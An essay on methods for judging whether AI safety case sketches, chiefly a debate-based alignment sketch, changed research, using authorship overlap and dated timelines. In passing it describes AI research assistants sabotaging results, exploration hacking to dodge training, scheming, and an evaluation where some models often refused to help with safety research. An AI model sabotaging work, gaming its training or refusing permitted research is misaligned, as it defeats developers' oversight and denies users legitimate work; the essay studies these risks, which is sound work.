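# How to tell whether an AI safety case sketch changed research or only relabeled it

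## Safety case sketches and the claim that they steer research

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the format in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and military equipment have since taken it up (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Since 2024 researchers have tried to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Nobody can write a full safety case for a model that does not exist yet, because much of the evidence is missing, so researchers write safety case sketches instead. A sketch outlines a safety case for a hypothetical AI system and marks the gaps, which are claims or pieces of evidence that the sketch needs and that research has not yet supplied.

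The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It hopes that safety case sketches will show researchers what to work on next. It is hard to tell from outside whether the sketches do this. A paper that fills a gap in a sketch may exist because of the sketch, or its authors may have been writing it anyway and added the sketch's vocabulary at the end.

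### From safety case to sketch

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the developer has met this objective, and the scope states the conditions under which the reasoning holds. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl, Sett and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in established industries, though most practitioners think they do. Evidence from those industries would not settle whether sketches steer research, because engineers wrote safety cases to justify decisions about a system, while AISI wants sketches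 to help plan research.

Safety engineers also criticize AI safety cases. In their field, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped, but Feakins and colleagues find that the AI versions mostly justify deployment after the developer has finished building. They also note that none of the AI work they list had been formally peer reviewed. A sketch that is a weak guide to deployment could still be a good list of open problems, but if it omits the development stage, its list of gaps probably will too.

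The main sketches differ in why the system is supposed to be safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) concerns a capable model whose safeguards keep the added risk from misuse below a threshold. Apollo Research led a paper on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, and Anthropic sketched components for the ASL-4 tier of its safety policy. Korbak and colleagues wrote a sketch on AI control. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) as the first detailed sketch to argue that the system itself is trustworthy, and the first to rest mainly on theory about training.

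| Date | Sketch | Authors | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* | Grosse | Anthropic |
| November 2024 | *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* | Balesni, Hobbhahn, Korbak, Clymer, Shlegeris and 11 others | Apollo Research (lead) |
| November 2024 | *Safety case template for frontier AI* | Goemans, Buhl, Schuett, Korbak, Wang, Hilton, Irving | Centre for the Governance of AI; AISI |
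| January 2025 | *A sketch of an AI control safety case* | Korbak, Clymer, Hilton, Shlegeris, Irving | Redwood Research; AISI |
| May 2025 | *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* | Buhl, Pfau, Hilton, Irving | AISI |
| May 2025 | *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* | Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk, Mai, Zhang, Davies | Independent; AISI |

### The debate sketch and one of its branches

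Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check directly. Training rewards the debater that wins, in the hope that arguing honestly is the best way to win.

Buhl and colleagues apply the method to an imagined AI company. The company gives research questions to an AI agent in an offline datacentre, lets it work for perhaps 12 hours (in place of one or two weeks of human labour), takes out a paper and resets the datacentre. The harm they fear is sabotage, such as faked results. Their argument that the agent will not manage it has four key claims:

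1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. More exactly, it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly looser bound, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, because effective sabotage takes some number Z of bad actions and the agent cannot fit that many into one run.

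The fourth claim rests on arithmetic. With invented numbers, 2,000 actions at ε = 0.001 give two expected errors, far below a Z of 50. The authors assume the worst case by treating each error as though a skilled adversary had chosen it.

The sketch sets out its argument in a notation called claims, arguments, evidence. Every claim either splits into subclaims or rests on evidence, and objections that would undo the evidence, called defeaters, appear beside it. The second key claim, numbered C2.2, shows how a gap emerges. Nobody can check directly whether a superhuman agent's answers are true, which is why debate is needed. The sketch therefore compares the agent with an imaginary procedure, M, that would lay out every possible argument and counterargument and put each line of reasoning to a (simulated) human judge. Running M would take far too much computation. A debate follows one path through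 the same tree of arguments, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which of them is better without exploring every move.

C2.2 then requires that the agent's outputs in equilibrium match those of a slightly perturbed M (C3.4), and that for most tasks every slightly perturbed version of M gives true outputs (C3.5). The perturbation is included because real training only gets close to equilibrium. C3.5 in turn requires that arguing down a tree is a good way of finding truth (C4.4), that the human judgments are free of large systematic error (C4.5), and that small changes in the input probabilities do not flip the final answer (C4.6). The paper's term for this last property is stability.

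A hypothetical example shows how the procedure can fail. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent subclaims, and the procedure returns "yes" when their joint probability exceeds one half. Lowering the probability of each subclaim from 0.94 to 0.93 lowers the joint probability from about 0.54 to about 0.48, which changes the result from "yes" to "no".

The evidence box below C4.6, E5.5, is blank. The authors write that they do not yet know how to support the claim, but they explain why it matters. Earlier debate protocols suffer from obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with feasible computation. In a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, one system breaks a conclusion into subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them. The authors hope this protocol avoids the problem, but it needs stability to be useful. It returns no answer on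 an unstable question, so the failure reduces usefulness more than safety. Future work might transform an unstable M into a stable one, or remove the stability requirement by aiming at honesty instead of correctness.

Other gaps, such as C3.4, have a more specific form. The authors want a proof that the protocol approximates M, and they expected prover-estimator debate to deliver it. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk given that April, Pfau (2025) described the protocol as already in progress. A later paper that fills this gap is therefore much weaker evidence of steering than one that fills the blank box under stability.

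Buhl and colleagues end with five areas for further research:

- Improved debate protocols, which would avoid obfuscated arguments, need less computation, do without stability, catch debaters who use a term differently in different subclaims, and limit the damage from systematic human error.
- Empirical testing and optimisation. Most earlier experiments used one dataset, QuALITY, and simple debates with little recursion. It is open whether training reliably reaches equilibrium and whether obfuscated arguments turn up in practice.
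- Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. The authors call the lack of any guarantee against this a major gap.
- High-stakes contexts, where a few errors can do great harm. The third and fourth key claims break down there.
- The step from honesty to alignment, meaning how far truthful answers carry over into safe actions.

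They do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is also no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols, which include debate, in production. So for now, any effect of the sketch has to show up in research.

### What AISI says the sketches are for

UK AISI had tied sketches to research planning before the debate sketch existed. In 2024, its *Safety cases at AISI* announced a series of sketches, on the grounds that mapping the evidence for each safety method would help decide where more research was needed. In May 2025, AISI's alignment team published a fuller plan in a post on its research agenda. The team would break proposals for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) into safety case sketches, identify the gaps,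 and restate them as well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. It would then find and fund researchers with the right expertise who did not yet work on alignment.

The plan is based on the view that researchers drift towards elegant or easily tested questions because the most useful project often depends on what others are doing, and these dependencies are hard to see. A shared map would let many people work in parallel. AISI's team thought there were already enough problems for ten times as many alignment theorists. Funding followed through the Alignment Project, and UK AISI announced the fund's first 60 grants in February 2026.

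Buhl and colleagues write that working on the debate sketch clarified their thinking, suggested research directions and formed the basis of the alignment section of AISI's agenda.

Yet UK AISI concedes in its agenda post that the problems it lists "are not novel to the safety case sketch", though it adds that the sketch clarifies exactly what has to be solved and which assumptions a solution may use. The problems fall into four categories: better oversight protocols, protocols that withstand systematic human error, ways to prevent exploration hacking, and online training to counter the shift from training to deployment. These categories only partly overlap with the paper's five areas, and they do not include the step from honesty to alignment.

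This makes the claim much narrower. If the problems were already known, the plan has to help by stating them more clearly and by bringing in people who would not otherwise have worked on them. AISI did not claim that the plan would produce new topics, so searching the later literature for topics that nobody had raised before May 2025 would not test its claim.

Pfau made a related point in his talk. He hoped that replacing debate with a different oversight method would lead to the same subproblems. Those subproblems would then matter even if debate failed. But it would also be harder to show that the sketch influenced research, because researchers may well reach the same subproblems without it.

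### Five things that can happen to research

Follow-up work is research that comes after a sketch and addresses one of the sketch's gaps, whether or not the sketch caused it. A piece of follow-up work may reflect any of five outcomes, sometimes more than one. The examples are invented and all concern stability.

- Redirection is a change in the question, method or people of a research project that would not have happened, or not then, without the sketch. A game theorist who had planned a year on auctions reads the sketch and spends the year on stability.
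- Acceleration moves only the date. A team that meant to study stability in 2027 starts in 2025.
- Sharpening means stating an existing problem more exactly, so that the same people work on a better defined version of it. Two debate researchers had been asking whether noise spoils debates. Now they ask how far the estimator's probabilities can shift before the answer flips.
- New people on an old question: a complexity theorist with no history in alignment sets out to prove a theorem about stability that others had proposed years before.
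- Relabeling is describing work that would have been done anyway in the terms of the sketch. A group finishes a paper on noisy debates that it began two years earlier, and adds a paragraph saying that it addresses C4.6.

Acceleration and new people both count as redirection under the wide definition. They have separate names because the evidence for them differs. Dates and plans show whether work started earlier, while career histories and payrolls show whether someone new entered the field.

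A sketch's effect on research is the difference between what researchers did after it was written and what the same researchers would have done without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five papers on stability appear in the two years after a sketch and that four of them would have appeared anyway. The effect is one paper, even if all five cite the sketch. If a sketch only relabels research, its effect is zero because only the wording has changed. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the sketch, so every method for judging its influence has to estimate that.

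How much a sketch appears to have changed research also depends on the comparison. Without the debate sketch, AISI might still have had an alignment team, a budget and an interest in debate, because Irving had worked on the method since 2018. The fair comparison is therefore with an AISI that had some other planning document. Comparing the present with a world in which AISI funded no alignment research would credit the sketch with all the research AISI funded.

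Sharpening can be very useful, but it is the outcome that a count of topics or people is most likely to miss. UK AISI's own example is a problem it calls eliciting bad contexts, which means finding the circumstances in which a model that seems well behaved would act differently. According to UK AISI, isolating this problem lets researchers who study the insides of models aim at one goal without decoding a whole network, and lets researchers who design oversight methods assume a solution and work on their own part. Nobody has to change fields, but the work has a clearer target and failed attempts are easier to recognize.

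Sharpening a research question is sometimes hard to distinguish from redirecting it, because stating a problem more exactly can turn it into a different problem. A reasonable test is whether the researchers would have counted a solution to the new version as progress on what they were already trying to do. If so, the sketch sharpened their question. The exact version may also draw in outsiders later. For example, a complexity theorist can do little with a request to make debate safe, but can start work on a theorem about when an unstable computation has a stable equivalent.

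## Authorship overlap and the problem of sketches written by insiders

People who already work on a method are usually best placed to write a safety case sketch based on it, because they know which proofs are half finished and which experiments went badly. They would probably have kept working on those problems without a sketch, so when a later paper fills one of the gaps, it makes sense to check first whether they wrote it.

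Few people write sketches. Geoffrey Irving, Benjamin Hilton, Tomek Korbak and Joshua Clymer each co-wrote three of the six listed earlier. Feakins and colleagues say that AISI's sketches build directly on a framework that Clymer and three co-authors published in 2024. Clymer also commented on the debate sketch. With so few people involved, it is unsurprising if a follow-up paper shares authors with a sketch.

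### Why a paper can match a sketch without coming from it

Suppose a research group that has worked on debate for years writes a safety case sketch in spring, then publishes a proof in summer that closes one of the sketch's gaps. Both may come from the group's prior agenda, meaning the line of research its members were pursuing before the sketch. If so, the prior agenda is a common cause of the two documents, and the proof would have appeared without the sketch, even though the timing suggests that the sketch led to it.

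Sketches can look very productive because busy research teams write them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five research topics are busy and five are quiet. Over two years, teams on each busy topic publish eight papers and teams on each quiet topic publish one, with or without a sketch. If only the busy teams write sketches, topics with a sketch will produce eight times as many papers as topics without one, even though the sketches contributed nothing. A better test would compare busy topics that have a sketch with equally busy topics that lack one. That comparison isn't possible for debate, because there is only one debate programme and its longest-serving theorist co-wrote the sketch.

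Causation can also run in reverse, from the later paper to the earlier sketch. A paper usually takes shape long before it is published, so people who know the draft can build its strengths and weaknesses into a sketch. Buhl and colleagues say they wrote the debate sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, while that protocol was still forthcoming. That choice shaped several parts of the sketch. The prover and the estimator have different jobs in this protocol, so the sketch defines efficiency by comparing the two, and allows the estimator only a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. Buhl and colleagues also call for protocols that catch debaters who use one term in two senses. This is a gap only because prover-estimator debate doesn't catch them, since an older protocol, cross-examination, already does.

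One of the open problems in UK AISI's research agenda comes directly from an unpublished proof. The proof required the prover to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue, and AISI's team asked whether anyone could weaken this requirement. A later paper that weakened it would closely match the agenda because the unpublished draft had supplied the problem.

Reverse causation affects some gaps more than others. Exploration hacking and systematic human error would be problems for most methods that train a model on human judgments, and Buhl and colleagues expect their argument to apply to better protocols. So each gap has to be tested separately, by considering whether the authors would have listed it if they had never seen the draft.

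The remaining difficulty is overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause and would have happened without any one of them. Suppose a theorist reads AISI's list in May and starts work on systematic human error. If she had missed the list, she would have read another group's agenda in June and started on the same problem. The list did prompt her work, but she started only a month earlier than she would have without it.

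A reader raised this possibility in the comments under AISI's agenda. The reader did not expect debate to "pan out" but was glad that it still led to subproblems that would be broadly useful. The work could also have started from other questions, such as what would make updating a system on human feedback work, which the reader associated with ARC (the Alignment Research Center), or what would make model-based reinforcement learning work, where a system plans with a learned model of its surroundings.

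UK AISI writes in its post that ARC and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI project aim at roughly the same target as debate, namely honest systems. The post's list of open problems also includes some that ARC had already set out, such as settling the computational no-coincidence conjecture. If a mathematician at ARC settles it, she will have solved a problem on AISI's list that she would have been working on anyway.

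Still, this is one reader's suggestion, and the reader did not work out which gaps the other framings would produce. As a small experiment, someone who has not read the debate sketch could list the obstacles to making one of the other framings work, and a second person could count how many of them appear in the sketch.

The reader also sorted AISI's problems into theorems about specific debate ideas and attempts to make fuzzy notions exact. Overdetermination is a small worry for the theorems, since a researcher who starts from model-based reinforcement learning is unlikely to end up asking how accurately a prover must estimate probabilities. The larger worry is common cause, because debate researchers would have worked on those theorems anyway. For a formal definition of honesty, overdetermination is the main worry, since people could come to it from many directions. The follow-up work most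 informative about influence would be a debate-specific result by people with no earlier connection to debate.

### Counting shared authors

Authorship overlap is the degree to which the same people wrote the sketch and the follow-up work. Let S be the set of people who wrote the sketch, F the set who wrote the follow-up work, and P the set who had published on the prior agenda before the sketch came out. Vertical bars stand for the number of people in a set. Three simple measures are then:

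- Jaccard overlap, |S ∩ F| / |S ∪ F|: the number of people on both author lists, divided by the number on at least one of them. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nobody in common score 0.
- Share new to the sketch, |F \ S| / |F|: the fraction of follow-up authors who did not write the sketch.
- Prior-agenda share, |F ∩ P| / |F|: the fraction of follow-up authors who had already published on the prior agenda.

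Jaccard overlap falls as a team adds people, even if every original member stays. If a sketch's four authors all write the next paper with twelve colleagues, the overlap is only 4/16. The prior-agenda share avoids this problem but needs a rule for who belongs in P. A broad enough rule makes almost everyone an insider, so whoever does the count should set the rule before looking at the follow-up paper.

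One shared author is weak evidence of a joint agenda if few people work on the subject. If four sketch authors and three paper authors were picked independently at random from a field of 100 people, the two teams would share at least one member about 12% of the time. In a field of 30, they would do so about 36% of the time.

Gathering the data is mostly clerical, but two mistakes are easy to make. One is failing to record which version of a preprint was used, since author lists change between versions. The other is matching people by surname alone. For example, Benjamin Hilton co-wrote the debate sketch, while Jacob Hilton only commented on it.

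### The first prover-estimator preprint

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol the sketch relies on. It proves that, if arguments are stable enough, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. It is the most obvious follow-up to the sketch, because the sketch calls for a proof of this kind.

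Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras wrote the first preprint. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving wrote the sketch. Of these six people, only Irving wrote both, so the Jaccard overlap is 1/6. Two of the three preprint authors did not co-write the sketch, so on these figures the preprint looks like mainly outside work.

The prior-agenda share gives the opposite impression. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, earlier theory on the design of debate protocols consists mainly of two papers: the original 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, and a paper on doubly-efficient debate first released in 2023. A reasonable choice for P is everyone who wrote either paper. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrote the 2023 paper, so their prior-agenda share is 3/3.

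The two projects are also close in substance. The 2023 protocol avoided obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion, which meant debaters had to write out the full argument for every claim. The newer protocol is an attempt to restore recursion. The work was therefore fully continuous despite the low Jaccard overlap. The same three people had moved on to the next difficulty in their own programme and were already working on it when the sketch appeared.

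Author lists also leave out much of the contact between the two teams. Buhl and colleagues thank Brown-Cohen for comments on the sketch. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper thanks Buhl for discussions about how the work relates to debate safety cases, and Pfau and Benjamin Hilton for detailed comments. So every author of the sketch either co-wrote the paper or advised on it. Both teams also thank Jacob Hilton and Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

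The same formula can also count people named in the acknowledgments. If they count equally with authors, the sketch has 12 names and the July 2026 version of the paper has 14. Seven names are on both lists and 19 are on at least one, so the overlap is 7/19, or about 0.37. With authors alone, it is 1/9, or about 0.11.

Acknowledgments are a rough measure, however. They can stand for one email or for months of discussion, and authors choose whom to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, for not accepting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. A script that collects names from acknowledgments might well count Lean as a person.

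Comparing employers, another common way to look for ties, would have been misleading here. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras work at Google DeepMind, so a count by employer would treat them as outsiders to an AISI sketch, although they had written a debate paper with one of the sketch's authors. On the July 2026 version, Irving lists his affiliation as an organisation called Resolution, and his work on the paper at AISI appears only in a footnote, so anyone who collected just the affiliations would find no link between the paper and AISI. Earlier co-authorship is the best of the wider ties to check in this case, because it identifies all three original authors.

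### The three theorists who joined later

The July 2026 version has three more authors: Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin. None of them wrote the sketch or either of the two earlier theory papers. With six authors on the paper, the Jaccard overlap with the sketch falls from 1/6 to 1/9 and the share new to the sketch rises to 5/6. Neither change is informative, since Irving is still an author and nobody left. The fall in the prior-agenda share, from 3/3 to 3/6, is more interesting, because half the team now comes from outside the small group that had built the theory of debate. (Matching by surname would fail again here. Xinyi Chen and Angelica Chen co-wrote a 2023 paper on learning algorithms for debate games, but neither of them is Lijie Chen.)

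The order of the names does not show who did most, because they are listed alphabetically in two groups, the original three and then the newcomers. But a footnote credits Chen, Li and Xun with finding and fixing an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint.

The error was in the definition of stability, the property that small mistakes about subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. The earlier preprint used conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own.

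When mistakes are linked, an estimator's marginal probabilities can be nearly right while its conditional probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two subclaims are both true, and the estimator puts a 99% chance on both being true and a 1% chance on both being false. Its marginal probability for each subclaim is only one percentage point off. But conditional on the first subclaim being false, it is certain that the second is false too, which is as wrong as a probability can be. A definition that limits only conditional mistakes excludes this case, while one that limits marginal mistakes includes it. The corrected theorem therefore requires arguments to withstand mistakes that occur together.

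This is serious work on a debate-specific problem by people from outside the programme, so it comes closer than anything in the first preprint to the informative kind of follow-up work. It also concerns stability, for which the debate sketch has a blank evidence box. The correction states what stability has to mean for the theorem to hold, but it does not fill that box, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open when real arguments have the property.

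Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not explain how Li, Xun and Chen came to the problem. In their acknowledgments, they list support for Li from computer scientist Scott Aaronson's grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and for Xun from an institute for the foundations of machine learning funded by the US National Science Foundation. They list no funding for Chen, and none from AISI for any of the three. That makes recruitment through an AISI grant less likely, but researchers often take up a problem without a grant for it.

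The three may have read the preprint and noticed that its proof did not work, or one of the original authors may have asked them to check it. They may also have come through AISI's agenda, in which the team said it was keen to hear from complexity theorists. In the first two cases, the prior agenda deserves the credit for their arrival. In the last, AISI's plan does, and the sketch deserves credit only as far as the plan depended on it. The preprint seems the most likely route, because people find errors in a proof by reading it, and the sketch contains no proof. But this is a guess, which could be checked by asking the three.

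### Different authors at the same institute

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), which AISI published in April 2026, has no authors in common with the debate sketch. The researchers tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the users and the tool results. The tasks included generating training data meant to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers confirmed no case of sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help.

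The study is about sabotage by an AI research assistant, which the debate sketch tries to rule out, so someone looking for signs of the sketch's influence might count the study as follow-up work by new people. The figures seem to support this only if they leave out where people worked.

| | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, first preprint | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, July 2026 | Souly and colleagues |
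|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Also wrote the debate sketch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1/6 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Share new to the sketch | 2/3 | 5/6 | 5/5 |
| Prior-agenda share (debate theory) | 3/3 | 3/6 | 0/5 |
| Share who did the work at AISI | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/5 |

Of the three, the case study has the least overlap in authors with the sketch but the closest link through a shared employer. That employer can itself be a common cause of both projects. Colleagues attend the same meetings and hear about the same threats. An institute worried about research sabotage has reason both to argue about how training could prevent it and to test whether current models attempt it, and it could do either without the other.

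Here too, AISI's evaluators could have reached the topic by several routes that had nothing to do with debate. Souly and colleagues credit their threat model to four publications from Anthropic, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind, and do not cite the sketch. One of the four, a 2024 paper on sabotage evaluations, is older than the sketch.

It is unclear whether the study addresses one of the sketch's gaps. The sketch assumes the worst about every error, so evidence that a model rarely attempts sabotage has no role in its argument. Buhl and colleagues do think tests of a system's behaviour could support a separate argument alongside it. Counting shared authors cannot settle whether the study addresses a gap, because that depends on what the study measured.

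The result also depends on which sketch one compares with the case study. Two of the case study's five authors, Robert Kirk and Xander Davies, appear to be the "R Kirk" and "X Davies" whom Feakins and colleagues list as co-authors on *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. If they are the same people, the case study and the safeguards sketch share two authors out of nine, a Jaccard overlap of 2/9. That is higher than the 1/6 between the debate sketch and the first preprint on the protocol it was written around, even though the case study and the safeguards sketch are less closely related. The safeguards sketch is about people misusing a model, while the case study is about a model undermining its own developer.

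### Insiders who change course and outsiders who arrive alone

Authorship overlap can still rule out some explanations. When the sketch's authors also write the follow-up paper, they already knew about the sketch, so the follow-up can't be an independent discovery. Either the sketch changed their research or they carried on as before. When the two teams share no authors, acknowledgments, employers or earlier papers, the follow-up is unlikely to continue the sketch authors' own agenda. The sketch may have influenced it, the resemblance may be a coincidence, or the new team may have relabeled its own project.

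None of the measures can distinguish between the remaining explanations. Insiders do change their minds, and writing a sketch could prompt this. In one small example, a reply under AISI's agenda post, apparently from a member of the team, said the exercise had made the writer think exploration hacking might be a larger part of the problem than they had believed. They found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

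Suppose the writer of that reply then dropped a planned project on debate protocols and spent a year on exploration hacking with their co-authors from the sketch. The Jaccard overlap would be 1, with nobody new to the sketch. The team would seem to be carrying on with its own work, but this would be a clear case of redirection. Discounting all work by insiders would therefore understate the effect of sketches on research, perhaps by a lot, because the people who write a sketch spend more time thinking about it than anyone else.

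Crediting the sketch with everything that outsiders do would be just as wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that their corrected stability condition corresponds to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that mathematicians already study in Boolean functions, which take a list of yes-or-no inputs and return a single yes or no. They cite a 2016 paper on it. A mathematician who showed that this quantity is low for some large and useful class of functions would help fill the sketch's gap on stability, and might do so without having heard of AI safety. The follow-up work would then have entirely new authors, even though the sketch had no effect on them.

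Authorship overlap is therefore more useful for choosing what to ask next than for determining whether a sketch changed research. A reviewer should ask what insiders had planned before they wrote the sketch, which an old proposal or talk may record, and how outsiders heard of the problem. For the prover-estimator paper, this would mean asking how the three theorists heard of the problem and what Irving had already planned.

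The influence of sketches would also be easier to detect if outsiders wrote them. Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers and a lawyer at the University of York, wrote their own example of a safety argument, about deceptive AI systems and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They have no programme of alignment experiments to continue, so their prior agenda would be a poor explanation if an alignment team took up a problem from their example. But they drew on the existing sketches, and the team could have found the same problem there, so the influence of their example would still be uncertain.

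## Publication dates and the order of events

The debate sketch came out on 6 May 2025, and the first prover-estimator preprint followed 41 days later, on 16 June. Work on the protocol probably began before the sketch came out, because 41 days is very little time to invent a protocol, prove that it works and write it up. The publication dates alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the preprint was a response to a gap identified in the sketch.

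Comparing the start of a project with the researchers' first exposure to the sketch is more useful than comparing publication dates. First exposure is when anyone on the project first learned what the sketch would contain, whether from the published paper, a draft, a talk or a conversation. In an invented example, two teams publish papers on stability on the same day in October 2025, and both first read the sketch in June. One team started its project in January and the other in July. The sketch could have prompted only the project that started in July.

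A sketch can only have prompted a project that started after the team saw it, but that order alone doesn't prove influence. The second team might have started in July anyway. The sketch might still have changed the first project halfway through, so a reviewer should also date any change of direction.

### Finding out when a project started

Researchers seldom record the day they begin a project, so a reviewer usually has to work with a range of possible start dates. The range runs from the last date on which the researchers clearly had not begun to the earliest dated trace of the project. The date they first saw the sketch also falls within a range, from the first circulated draft to the first sign that someone on the project had seen it.

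If the latest date the project could have started is before the earliest date its researchers could have seen the sketch, the sketch did not prompt the project. If the earliest possible start is after the latest possible exposure, the sketch could have prompted it. If the two date ranges overlap, the order can't be determined from the dates alone.

Preprint servers are the easiest place to look, because they record when authors upload each version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues submitted their first version on 16 June 2025. They must have begun the work well before then, so the date gives only the latest possible start. Using the first version matters, because a bibliography that lists only the July 2026 version would date the work more than a year late. Conference dates can also be too late. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), which presents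 their previous protocol, appeared at a 2024 conference, but the preprint was online by November 2023.

Code repositories can give earlier dates. On 27 November 2023, Irving (2023) posted *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean, saying that he had put a formal proof of the 2023 result in a public repository. He added that the basic setting was now in place "in case we want to formalize follow-up results". So he was already considering a sequel 17 months before the sketch, though this doesn't show that he had started on prover-estimator debate. A repository's dates can be too early if a team reuses an old repository for a new project, or too late if the team develops code privately and publishes it without its history.

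Talks often describe work that is months from publication. The web page for Pfau's talk is dated 23 April 2025, which may be when the host posted the recording. If so, he gave the talk earlier, and 23 April is still a safe latest date for anything he described in it.

A grant application may be the best record, because researchers use it to describe their plans before doing the work. If they proposed the same theorem in an application written before the sketch, that would be strong evidence that the theorem did not depend on the sketch. But applicants sometimes propose work they have half finished, so the date of an application also shows only the latest the work could have started. Funders rarely publish applications, so a reviewer would normally have to ask the researchers for a copy.

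A reference to "forthcoming" work in someone else's dated document shows that the project existed by then, but not how far it had got. An author can add such a reference on the last day of editing, so it doesn't show that the two projects developed together.

The earliest date a project could have started is harder to establish from any of these records. A researcher who doesn't mention a project in a talk may prefer not to discuss it yet. A statement such as "we have no approach to this problem" is better evidence that work hadn't begun, and the blank evidence box for stability in the debate sketch is close to such a statement.

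### The debate timeline

Prover-estimator debate addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described long before the sketch. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 20 June 2024) discussed "recent and ongoing work" on the theory of debate and its relationship to that problem. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the result to a wider audience the day after the preprint appeared.

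| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem |
| November 2023 | The doubly-efficient debate preprint appears, and Irving announces the code |
| 20 June 2024 | Brown-Cohen posts on ongoing work about obfuscated arguments |
| By 23 April 2025 | Pfau presents a debate safety case and calls the new protocol "in progress work" |
| 6 May 2025 | Buhl and colleagues publish the sketch and call the protocol "forthcoming" |
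| May 2025 | UK AISI calls the protocol "work-in-progress" and mentions an unpublished proof |
| 16 June 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues submit the first preprint |
| July 2026 | The corrected version appears, with three more authors |

Pfau described the protocol at least 13 days before the sketch came out, so the published sketch cannot have prompted the protocol's first version. He said that Brown-Cohen was leading the work at Google DeepMind and that the protocol would need assumptions about the stability of arguments. By May there was a proof of completeness, the property that an honest prover can always win, but Buhl and colleagues still called it an open question whether the protocol would avoid obfuscated arguments.

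The publication date is also an unreliable guide to when researchers first encountered the sketch. Pfau worked through a debate safety case in his talk, including exploration hacking and the use of learning theory against it. Anyone in the audience who then started a project on exploration hacking could have been responding to the sketch before it was published.

The July 2026 correction is different because the three theorists who found the error joined later, and the proof containing it became public only on 16 June 2025. Unless they saw a draft, they started after the sketch came out, so going by the dates, either the sketch or the preprint could have influenced them.

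### Did drafting the sketch influence the protocol?

A sketch can influence research before it is finished. Pfau said in his talk that AISI already had a draft of the debate safety case. Both the draft and the protocol therefore existed by 23 April 2025, but these dates don't establish which came first. Irving worked on both, and may have first discussed the sketch before anyone began writing it.

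The problem that the protocol tries to solve was described more than ten months before the sketch, in the 2024 paper *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. An AI system may be able to follow a short computation that humans cannot check, while the version that humans can check is too long to write out. Debaters could use the short version as a guide and explore only one path through the long one, but natural designs for doing this run into obfuscated arguments.

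The need for stability is even older, and Brown-Cohen and Irving trace it to the original post on obfuscated arguments. Another assumption is that the two debaters have similar abilities, so that neither can easily hide a flaw from the other. When a commenter complained that this was unclear in the paper, Irving replied that the researchers had assumed it "for years" and had failed to spell it out.

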